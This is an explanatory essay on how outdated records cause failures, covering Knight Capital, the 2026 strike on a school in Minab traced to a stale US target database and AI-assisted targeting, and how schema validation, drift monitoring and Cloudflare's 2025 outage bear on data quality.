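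The exchange's pause might have helped, while the firms' pauses did harm, because the exchange stopped everybody at once. A firm that switches off its own system takes away a buyer but leaves the sellers in the market. The exchange's five-second pause gave other participants time to respond, but it was far too short for anyone to investigate a suspicious price. A hospital considering an automatic stop on payments would face a similar trade-off, because its honest suppliers would still need their money while the system was off.

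### Less checking without visible harm

The strongest evidence against blaming speed comes from the software company. Output per active developer rose from 21 changes a month to 44 and human review shrank, but He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later undid. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

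If the reviewers' catch rate (c in the formula for W) had really dropped from 80% to 20%, the share of faulty changes that got through would have quadrupled, and some sign of that should have appeared. The AI reviewers may have caught what the humans no longer did, or the lost human reviews may never have caught much, in which case the company gave up little by losing them.

The remaining reviewers also did not rush AI-written changes. These changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month, and were about as likely to receive a human review.

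He and colleagues read the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and note that counting reverts and quick fixes misses many defects, incidents and long-term maintenance problems. Somebody must also notice a fault before reverting the change, which may take longer when fewer people have read the code. Software is also a favourable case, because a company can usually undo a bad change.

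Slow review can also miss errors. Power Peg lost its counter in 2005, and nobody at Knight noticed in the seven years before the crash, much as reviewers repeatedly missed the school in Minab. From 2011 the firm's compliance staff reviewed its trading controls at length but never considered that the order-sending system itself might malfunction. More time for the same review would not have helped, because the reviewers were looking at other things.

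Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted the system involved and added a check of the test data to a checklist. Ten months later, according to the SEC, the firm still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

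## The strike on the Minab school, February 2026

Unlike Knight, the US military seems to have had a test for outdated data when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen reports for CNN that senior commanders approved the strikes despite warnings in the military's databases that intelligence on some Iranian targets was severely out of date. One strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

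The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The public evidence consists of satellite photographs, a UN investigation and the accounts of officials who spoke anonymously to a few news organisations. Some of the news reports may share a source. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the failures behind the strike, but says Bloomberg asked the military for comment, so the newspaper may have reprinted a Bloomberg story.

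### From naval base to school

The school stands on the same block as a base of the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its building once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the building was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed that the nearby watchtowers were gone and that the building had three public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls. It is not clear exactly when the school opened. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* describes a December 2025 image of dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

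On the day of the strike, the military's target database still listed the building as a military facility. The entry had probably been out of date for about ten years.

According to The Decoder, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the authoritative database the military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders.

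Reviewers looked at the building several times without correcting the entry. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US Senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Such a review can do harm because it gives an old entry a new date, which the next reviewer may take as a sign that someone has checked the building itself.

The imagery behind the target was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that describes a 2018 satellite image with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both dates are right, the school was already visible from above when the target imagery was taken, so the imagery's age does not fully explain the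 mistake. Albergotti's sources call the changes subtle and say that reviewers who did not compare current photographs with older ones had little reason to doubt the entry. A walled yard with a pitch may still look like part of a base to someone expecting one. An internet search would have been easier to interpret, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

### The strike and the death toll

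American and Israeli air strikes began across Iran at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International. The provincial governor said that the school was hit an hour later. Erfan reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three missiles in rapid succession. It estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

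Iranian state media reported the highest death toll, 182 people, including 168 children and 14 teachers. Iranian officials said at least 175 people were killed, according to The New York Times. In July, a group of UN special rapporteurs (2026), independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council, wrote to the US government that they had received information that at least 168 people died.

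Two other counts are lower. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, made up of 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, although those groups add up to 155. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel separate from the rapporteurs, counted 157 dead, including 123 children, but *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026) gives the mission's figure as at least 156. The mission's count is probably the best available because it is recent and its investigators work for neither government.

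### The databases behind the target

The authoritative database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees it and built it up from the 1980s, and it still relies heavily on people typing in information. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system. The Decoder, which gives this history, adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

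The DIA passed on a code that labelled the Minab school building as a military target. Officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used the DIA's data to create the strike coordinates and were responsible for checking that data. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but The New York Times notes that officers sometimes leave information unverified in the opening days of a war. Each of the three organisations handling the target could easily have assumed that another had checked it.

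The DIA had also historically given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. President Trump then made the navy a main target of the war. False records may therefore have made up a much larger share of the records in use than of the whole database, as with the welfare office that deals mostly with people who move house.

Woodcock and Dorsey describe a former DIA analyst's testimony in a Sky documentary. He says internal rules required the agency to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but facility records went years without review. Analysts routinely warned senior staff, he says, but they considered the level of maintenance acceptable. He also says Iran had hundreds of thousands of potential targets and the agency had done the full work on very few of them.

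A rough calculation shows how much such a rule could reduce errors. Suppose that one military building in 200 turns civilian each year, a rate chosen only for illustration. On a list that nobody has checked for ten years, about 49 of every 1,000 entries would be false. If staff revalidated each entry every five years, on a rolling basis, about 12 would be false, provided that they noticed the changes.

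### The last checks before a strike

Albergotti's sources say that the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate target", one the military selects in advance. Human reviewers normally check such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Reviewers must already suspect a problem to request the comparison, even though it is probably the best way to find one.

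American doctrine also includes an optional step, target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether Central Command used it.

Finally, there were the automatic warnings, which CNN first reported in July. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were built into the platform on which the Pentagon develops targets. According to Common Dreams, which also summarises the CNN report, they notified senior officers that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's three sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", because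 they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. This is the most important claim for judging whether speed was to blame for the strike, but it rests on three anonymous sources.

### Maven and the shrinking staff

American officers plan strikes with software called the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program for which Google designed software to help analysts review large amounts of video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over, according to Defense One (2026). Maven combines satellite images, radar, human intelligence and other data in one program. Officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. Maven can also suggest targets, rank them, and recommend munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents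 for it.

In the first 24 hours of the war, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven.

Sources disagree about how many of these targets AI chose. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, a model from xAI, generated 2,000 of the 5,000 targets that American forces engaged in the first four days. The New York Times, however, reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, since the same location could be called a "suggested target" or a "point of interest".

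The Minab compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, so finding it would not have required a language model. Maven could still have affected when the compound was hit. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets.

Fewer people were available to question targets as the number of targets rose. Kahn and colleagues' comparison with the 2003 targeting cell describes what the software makes possible, not how many staff worked on Iran. But Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. He could barely find people to fill the jobs as early as 2017, before Maven could have replaced them.

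The cuts to civilian-harm staff, who look for civilians in and around a target, were more recent and more deliberate. According to Bloomberg's investigation, as Erfan summarises it, the Pentagon under Hegseth cut their number by about 90%, to fewer than 20 across the department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. It is difficult to know what a full team would have achieved. Ten people reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would have had 100 each, but they could have started on a list of fixed targets weeks earlier.

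Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, believes nobody did any of this work. In Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, he lists the questions a targeter should have asked about such old data, including whether the building was still a military target and whether civilians were inside.

### The dispute over the cause

Albergotti's sources blame the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. If they are right, the school would probably have been hit even in a slower war, because the entry stayed wrong for about ten years, mostly in peacetime. The unread note of 2019 and the repeated reviews fit this explanation well. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected a common kind of human error in wartime.

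Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the mistake is harder to assess. Maven was in use and reportedly did not flag the school. But he writes that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, so perhaps nobody had used Maven to recheck a fixed one.

An essay on the Palestina Komitee website, apparently the one Kevin Baker wrote for the Guardian, also begins with the people who failed to update the database. It adds that others "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". Baker objects to a targeting process designed to leave out deliberation. Artificial Bureaucracy similarly argues that organisations remove the informal judgment on which their procedures depend. If deliberation was left out at Minab, there were probably few points at which someone with doubts could have stopped the strike.

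The evidence is mixed on whether commanders had a chance to deliberate. The analyst had doubts but no way to get them onto the target list, and the civilian-harm team had almost disappeared. But the process included a final review, an optional vetting step and automatic warnings, and commanders reportedly turned down the chance to deliberate.

Woodcock and Dorsey put more weight on speed. They argue that officers who work with AI increasingly approve its output instead of questioning the intelligence behind it, and that their screens make it hard to see where a fact came from. They see Minab as an example of a general problem and expect old intelligence to keep leading to strikes faster than anyone can verify it. CNN's account of commanders who skipped re-vetting to save time is good evidence that haste reduced the checking. It is weaker evidence against AI, because the commanders were rushing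 to have targets ready when the war began, and the officers who chose targets for the Belgrade campaign in 1999 were also in a hurry.

The number of targets is a less convincing cause. If the United States could have struck only 100 targets on the first day, a tenth as many, a Guards' navy base might well still have been one of them, since the navy was a priority and the missiles reached Minab within about an hour. But the same officers would have had ten times as long to look at each target.

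If faster targeting often leads to strikes based on outdated records, there should have been other mistakes like this one. At the invented rate used above, there would have been dozens on the first day alone. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in six weeks, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Adil Haque, a law professor quoted in Common Dreams, notes that the intelligence on many targets was over a decade old. The UN rapporteurs cite reports of damage to 1,507 Iranian schools, but this total includes Israeli strikes and does not separate direct hits from damage by nearby explosions. Only the military could say how many of its targets had changed use, and it has not done so.

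Bloomberg's investigation suggests another cause, that staff relied too much on Maven. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. This would be a case of automation bias. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company may be right about its responsibilities, but its answer makes the staff's mistake look worse, because it means they were counting on a check nobody had promised to do.

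This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's, in which software did flag the old intelligence. The warnings may have appeared in the target-development platform while the staff who expected an alert were looking at Maven. Or senior commanders may have seen the warnings and not passed them on. Better software could have fixed the first problem but not the second.

A few people doubt that the strike was a mistake. msukhareva, who writes the AI Realist newsletter, notes that an Al Jazeera investigation raised the possibility of a deliberate attack, but argues that stale data explains the strike. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. But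 an attack can be unlawful without being deliberate. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions and clearly failed to, and Woodcock and Dorsey say relying on intelligence known to be outdated is arguably reckless.

The reports suggest that neither the database nor the hurry alone explains the strike. Years of reviews failed to correct the entry, so extra time was not enough. But warnings identified the problem just before the war, and commanders reportedly would not take the time to deal with it. Re-vetting would probably have saved the school if it had involved comparing a new satellite image with one from 2013, or searching for the building online. Another look at the existing file would probably have led reviewers to revalidate the entry again.

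### The unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to Erfan, and a CNN source said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. On 11 March, The New York Times reported the preliminary finding that Central Command had used outdated DIA data. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation. Michigan Public (2026) reported that it would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike.

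Detecting the mistake did not necessarily help prevent others. Cohen's sources say that Central Command "locked down" the interviews and let only a handful of officers see them, although they could have been useful to commanders who were still launching strikes. The command also did not order the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official disputed the criticism and told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. He said the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and involved several layers, which required further examination.

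The investigating officer submitted a first version of the report to Central Command in April. Shalev reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, told Congress in May that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July, Kaine asked Hegseth why the school had stayed on the list after an analyst had raised concerns, and what formal procedures exist for reporting such concerns. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the inquiry's report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Two weeks after the elections, Amann and Dannenbaum's *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) still assessed the legality of the strike from the "available evidence".

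### Changes since the strike

The military has changed its targeting system without waiting to publish its findings. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, summarising a Bloomberg report from September, describes dozens of changes to Maven by Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity near targets, and has tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

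These changes address the mistake at Minab fairly directly. Checking public listings would have revealed the school, and a refresh before approval would make it harder to use an image from 2019 in 2026. The changes also make Maven do what some of the staff thought it already did. Palantir says the new features can find inconsistencies "that human review missed", which is close to what Albergotti said AI could do.

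A flag only helps if somebody acts on it, though, and CNN's sources say commanders had flags in February. The Yeshiva World does not say whether a commander can still override a flag, or has to give a reason for doing so. More flags could even make matters worse if most are false alarms and officers get used to dismissing them.

Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database. If it detects that a building has become a school, it can warn an analyst considering that target, but the false entry stays in MIDB until a person changes it. Anyone who reads MIDB without Maven will still see a military facility, much as the commanders did after an analyst's 2019 note.

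## How bad data enters machine learning systems and what input validation catches

Central Command took the Minab entry from a database that another agency maintained. Companies that build machine learning systems also usually depend on other people's data, and errors can enter when someone collects the data, copies it or changes the database that holds it. Many companies therefore automatically test incoming data before a model uses it. These tests are good at finding damaged data, but they normally miss records that are out of date.

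### Data cascades

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews that Google researchers held in mid-2020 with 53 people who built AI systems for purposes such as diagnosing cancer, assessing loans and detecting landslides. Twenty-three worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa, mostly Nigeria. The researchers were looking for data cascades, their name for chains of harmful effects that start with a neglected data problem. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more.

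The most common trigger, cited in 54.7% of the interviews, was change in the physical world. Developers had trained their models on clean data and then connected them to equipment that got dirty, moved or needed servicing. In an Indian road-safety project, even a slight movement of a camera in bad weather could stop the model from detecting traffic violations. An American landslide model compared images from before and after an event, and mistook new houses and roads for landslides. Comparing satellite images by computer, which might have saved the Minab school, could produce the same kind of false alarm.

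In 43.4% of the interviews, developers had made decisions about data from a field they did not know well. One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but the patrollers who received its predictions said the locations were wrong. Most poaching attacks had never been recorded, so the model could fail even if the data it had was current and undamaged. Another developer in India estimated that 10–15% of the insurance decisions his model learned from were inaccurate, and there was no way to correct them.

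Conflicting incentives were a trigger for 32.1%. Nurses, patrollers and farmers often collected data on top of their ordinary work for little extra pay. A community health worker lost interest in collecting good data because the pay was the same either way, and a few field workers made data up. Wildlife staff on one project often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded a position every hour instead of every five minutes.

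Finally, 20.8% described poor documentation. An American robotics team lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed its format without understanding how the team used it. By contrast, an aquaculture team saved much of its dataset because a note of when someone had taken a lunch break helped to explain a problem with the data.

Developers had few reasons to spend time on such details. Building a new model could lead to a publication or a better job, while careful data work went largely unnoticed. One interviewee complained about this, and the complaint became the paper's title. Many developers had also learned at university on small, clean datasets that someone else had prepared, but 74% of the developers had to collect data from scratch for their projects.

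The damage tended to appear late because the developers had no direct measure of data quality. They measured the model's accuracy instead, often on a portion of the same data set aside for testing. If the whole dataset leaves out most poaching, a model can do well on that test and still send patrols to the wrong places. Sambasivan (2021), in *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, adds that cascades often begin while a team is still deciding what data to collect. The cascades that started in the physical world took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always after the system was in use. People usually discovered the documentation problems by chance, while reading records by hand.

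The 92% is the share of participants who had met at least one cascade, not the share of projects that went wrong. Somebody who had worked on five projects, each with a 40% chance of a cascade, would have a 92% chance of having met at least one. The researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and could not watch anyone at work because of the pandemic. Participants could also describe only the problems they had eventually noticed. The comparisons between regions involve very few people. Conflicting incentives affected eight people in the African group (57.1%) and two in the American group (12.5%).

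Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that most cascades were avoidable. This is plausible, since a written note would have prevented some of them. But interviews can't establish it, because nobody reran the same project with better data work.

### Outages in production

Cascades leave technical debt, a phrase Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for software flaws that make later changes harder. Sculley and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning. One source of this debt is an unstable data dependency, an input that can change without a decision by the people who run the model. The robotics team had one because its collaborators could change the format of its data.

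Engineers usually write a report after a serious failure in a large system, and these reports are a better record than memories recounted in interviews. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examines outages at one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience with such systems. Most of the outages were not specific to machine learning. In the talk *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon (2021), another Google engineer, gives the shares as 30% inherent to machine learning and 40% inherent to distributed systems, which spread their work over many computers. McGlohon lists the usual causes as releases that engineers did not test properly, overloaded machines and unexpected interactions between systems.

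Papasian and Underwood classified the outages separately by whether they were specific to machine learning and by whether they were specific to distributed systems, so the 30% and the 40% may overlap. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022) attributes failures specific to machine learning to live data that differs from the training data, rare cases, and feedback loops in which a model's output affects the data it later learns from.

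These findings suggest that ordinary engineering precautions could prevent many outages. Underwood (2021) similarly notes in *SRE for ML* that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, scarce computing resources or wrong settings. But the findings come from one pipeline at a company with unusually good engineers, and a study of outages will miss most of the errors that stale records cause, because the system keeps running, as it did when the payment agent paid Marlow's old account. Monitoring the quality of a model's output is hard even at Google, where many people watch these systems, and Underwood (2021) says in *ML Outage Fable* that many incidents are "detected first in public".

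*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reports interviews with engineers who run machine learning systems. The researchers expected this work to be easier to automate than building the models, but found the opposite. The engineers relied on rules they wrote by hand and took turns being on call. *Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile Big Data and Machine Learning Services* sorted outages by cause, using the reports that engineers wrote afterwards. The number of outages from a single kind of cause, such as an experiment or a migration to a new system, often reached greater extremes than the total number did, so a simple average would be a poor guide to how many outages of one kind to expect.

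### How schema validation works

Schema validation is an automatic test that data has the expected fields, types, ranges and volume. The procedure is much the same in most systems:

1. An engineer writes a schema, which is a list of rules for each field, or a program infers one from earlier data.
2. When a new batch of data arrives, the program calculates statistics such as the number of rows, the share of empty values and the highest and lowest value in each field.
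3. The program compares the rows and the statistics with the schema.
4. If the data breaks a rule, the program raises an alarm.
5. The program, or an engineer who reads the alarm, blocks the batch or lets it through.

Breck and colleagues at Google published a system of this kind in 2019. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*. The system infers its schema from the model's training data, then checks each row for wrong types, missing values and numbers outside loose limits, such as a negative age. It mainly targets bugs in code, which Breck and colleagues considered a common source of errors in live data. Inferring the rules saves engineers a lot of writing, but it can turn an old fault in the data into a rule. If a third of the hospital's suppliers have never had a postcode on file, the system will probably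 treat postcodes as optional.

*Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes Amazon's system, which turns data quality rules into queries that compute totals over very large datasets. The system can update its results as a dataset grows. It also uses machine learning to suggest rules and to look for unusual changes in its quality measurements over time, such as a field that is normally 2% empty suddenly becoming 30% empty.

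In *Differential Data Quality Verification on Partitioned Data*, Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues compare the checks to unit tests, the small automatic tests that programmers write for individual pieces of code. Engineers can combine standard rules with their own code. But according to Shankar and colleagues, somebody has to list and adjust the rules for every field, and at a large company this becomes too much work as the data changes and staff leave.

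### Three payment records

Suppose the hospital's payment agent receives a batch of records on 1 October 2026. The schema requires an eight-digit account number and an amount between zero and £50,000. Three of the records contain a fault.

| Account number | Amount | Last checked with supplier | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4O718823 | £940 | June 2026 | Letter O typed instead of a zero | Caught |
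| 30558214 | −£1,860 | May 2026 | Amount below zero | Caught |
| 55290417 | £2,310 | March 2024 | Supplier closed the account in 2025 | Passed |

The letter O breaks the rule on types, and the negative amount breaks the rule on ranges. The third record meets every rule. A stricter schema would not help, because the account number did not change when the supplier closed the account. For the same reason, a schema would accept a fraudster's account number if it had eight digits.

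The hospital could catch the third record by adding a rule that blocks any account number nobody has checked in the past 12 months. A system that accepts engineers' own code, such as Amazon's, could easily run this rule. Getting staff to record the date of each check honestly is harder.

An age rule tests how recently a record was checked, which is a rough guide to whether it is true. Under a 12-month rule, an account that the supplier closes a week after the check will still pass for almost a year. The rule will also raise many false alarms. The office described earlier reviews its records every five years on a rolling basis, and 2% of its accounts change each year. A 12-month rule would flag 80% of its records, including about 96% of the false ones, but about 94% of the flagged records would be correct.

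To check whether the number is correct, the hospital needs a second source, such as the supplier or the supplier's bank. In this case the bank would normally reject the payment, so the hospital would soon discover the mistake. It could take longer to discover a payment to Marlow's old account, which is still open. The second source also has to be independent. A backup copy of the supplier file would contain the same errors as the original, and before the Belgrade bombing three databases all lacked the embassy's correct location.

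Calls to suppliers are also among the first checks to go when decisions speed up, whereas a schema takes almost no time to run.

### False alarms

Validation can cause problems even when the data is fine. Shankar and colleagues studied it at a large technology company whose models use tens of thousands of features, the input variables from which a model makes its predictions. With so many features, bugs have almost always damaged a few, often with little effect on the model. If the company ran a test with a 5% false alarm rate on 20,000 features every day, engineers would receive about 1,000 false alarms on a day when nothing was wrong.

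The company already had schema validation, which Shankar and colleagues call "necessary but not sufficient" because corrupted data kept getting through. It had also tried a tool whose alarm thresholds engineers had to adjust by hand, but the engineers eventually abandoned it. Other companies seem to have similar trouble. Shankar and colleagues cite 2021 research by Lwakatare and colleagues, which found that most engineering teams ignored validation alarms. The 97 emails that Knight's staff left unread were accurate, but people who receive enough such messages can't easily tell which ones matter.

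Engineers judge a test by its recall, the share of bad batches it catches, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are right. Either measure can be misleading on its own. A test that raises an alarm every day has perfect recall, but if only one day in six is bad, its precision is about 17%.

Shankar and colleagues built a tool called GATE to improve precision without missing many bad days. Each day it calculates six statistics for every feature, including the average, the share of values present and the number of distinct values, and measures how far each departs from its recent level. It then sorts the features into groups that tend to change together and averages the results within each group. A bug that affects several hundred related features therefore shows up as one unusual group instead of several hundred alarms. Finally, GATE compares the day with the most similar earlier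 days that were normal, because data from a Saturday often looks odd beside data from a Friday but should resemble data from other Saturdays.

The researchers tested GATE on about a month of data from each of two recommendation systems. At a setting that caught 90% of the bad days, its precision was on average 2.1 times that of an older method. The ratio was 2.9 on one system and 1.3 on the other, which had far more bad days. Doubling precision is a real gain, but doubling it from 20% would still leave three alarms in five false. The test was small. In the system where GATE did best, only about five to ten days counted as bad, depending on how large a fall in performance the researchers required.

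GATE also helped engineers diagnose problems that had already occurred. One model with more than 10,000 features had been performing badly for several days, and nobody could find the cause because most of its features looked unusual in some way. When engineers looked at the most unusual group, they saw that many of the features had names related to audio, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

However, GATE would not have found the closed account in the hospital's batch. Shankar and colleagues count a day's data as corrupted if a model retrained on it performs worse the next day. This definition suits a company that recommends videos, where a single wrong record hardly matters. One closed account among several thousand barely changes an average or a count of distinct values, so a tool that checks only such summaries will miss it.

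False alarms can also leave a system relying on older data. The company retrains its models several times a week on the latest data, and when a false alarm blocks the retraining, the previous model stays in use. Blocking every batch would keep out all corrupted data, but the model would soon be out of date.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. A change to a database stopped much of this traffic for about three hours, according to a report the company published that day (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare's Bot Management service uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or an automated program. The model depends on a file that lists its features. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network because operators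 of malicious bots change their methods quickly.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produced the file, as part of an effort to make it more secure and reliable. The query that built the file asked for the columns of a certain table without specifying which database to look in. This had never mattered, because the query could see only one database. After the change it could also see the underlying database, which contained the same columns, so the results included duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 features, and now it listed more than 200. (Cloudflare also describes the file as having doubled in size, which does not quite fit these figures.)

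The software that routes traffic had reserved memory for 200 features. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the newer version of the software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. An older version, which still served some customers, kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots then turned away many genuine visitors. The wrong scores could have been harder to notice than a crash, since the software appeared to be working.

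The duplicate rows were accidentally corrupted input, though they weren't stale and each described a real feature. A schema that limited the number of rows or forbade duplicates could have blocked the file before it left the database. The limit of 200 was in effect a check on volume, and the file failed it, but engineers had not given the software a safe way to respond, such as rejecting the new file and continuing to use the previous one.

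An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' traffic began to fail. Finding the cause took much longer. Cloudflare was updating its database one part at a time, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part had run the query. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs outside the company's network, also went down by coincidence, and some staff thought an attacker was targeting both.

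The engineers were not confident that the feature file was responsible until 13:37. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and replaced the bad one with an earlier version, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

Speed contributed to this outage because a bad file could reach the entire network before anyone had looked at it, and because the five-minute cycle produced confusing recoveries that delayed the diagnosis. But most of the detection time was spent working out what was wrong after an automated alarm had gone off, so a quicker alarm would have saved three minutes at most.

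In its first report, Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from its users, and to add more switches for turning features off everywhere. It did not promise to release configuration files in stages until a month later, after another configuration change caused an outage on 5 December. That outage affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

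Cloudflare explained in *Code Orange* (2025) that it already released new software gradually. Its own employees received each new version first, then free customers, then a growing share of the rest, and the system could restore the old version automatically if something went wrong. But configuration changes went everywhere within seconds. Cloudflare promised to release those in stages too by the end of March 2026.

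A later update, Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, reports that most internal configuration changes now go out gradually, and that programs must check that data from upstream is in the expected state. If a new feature file is unreadable, the software keeps using the old one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no old file, the software lets the traffic through.

Failing stale, which means using the previous file when a new one is rejected, suits bot detection, where an hour-old file is nearly as good as a new one and an outage is far worse. It would be riskier for the hospital. If the payment agent rejected a damaged supplier file and went back to last month's version, it would also restore any outdated account numbers that staff had corrected since then. Releasing the payments in stages might not reveal the mistake, because a payment to an old account that is still open goes through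 without an error.

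## What drift monitoring detects, and how late

Schema validation checks each batch of data against fixed rules, while drift monitoring compares it with earlier data. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between that data and the right answer. A drift monitor can raise an alarm even when every record is well formed, but it needs many records to do so, and a system may make a lot of decisions while they accumulate.

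### Changed inputs and changed answers

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. If the bank opens a branch near a university, more of its applicants will be students. The inputs have changed, but a student with a given income and debt may be as likely to repay as before. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) calls this virtual drift. If interest rates then rise and borrowers with the same income and debt default more often, the relation between the inputs and the right answer has changed, which is real drift.

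The bank can detect virtual drift from the applications alone. To detect real drift, it usually has to find out who repaid.

Sometimes only the measurement changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender then checks everyone's credit for marketing. Every customer gains an enquiry and appears riskier, though nobody's finances are worse. The usual tests can't distinguish this from a real change in the customers, so somebody has to investigate.

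### Two common tests

Suppose 50% of the hospital's invoices used to be small, 30% medium and 20% large. In the latest batch, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares running totals. From the smallest invoices upwards, the old totals are 50%, 80% and 100%, and the new ones are 40%, 70% and 100%. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

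Here F(x) and G(x) are the shares of old and new records at or below the value x. In this case D is 0.10.

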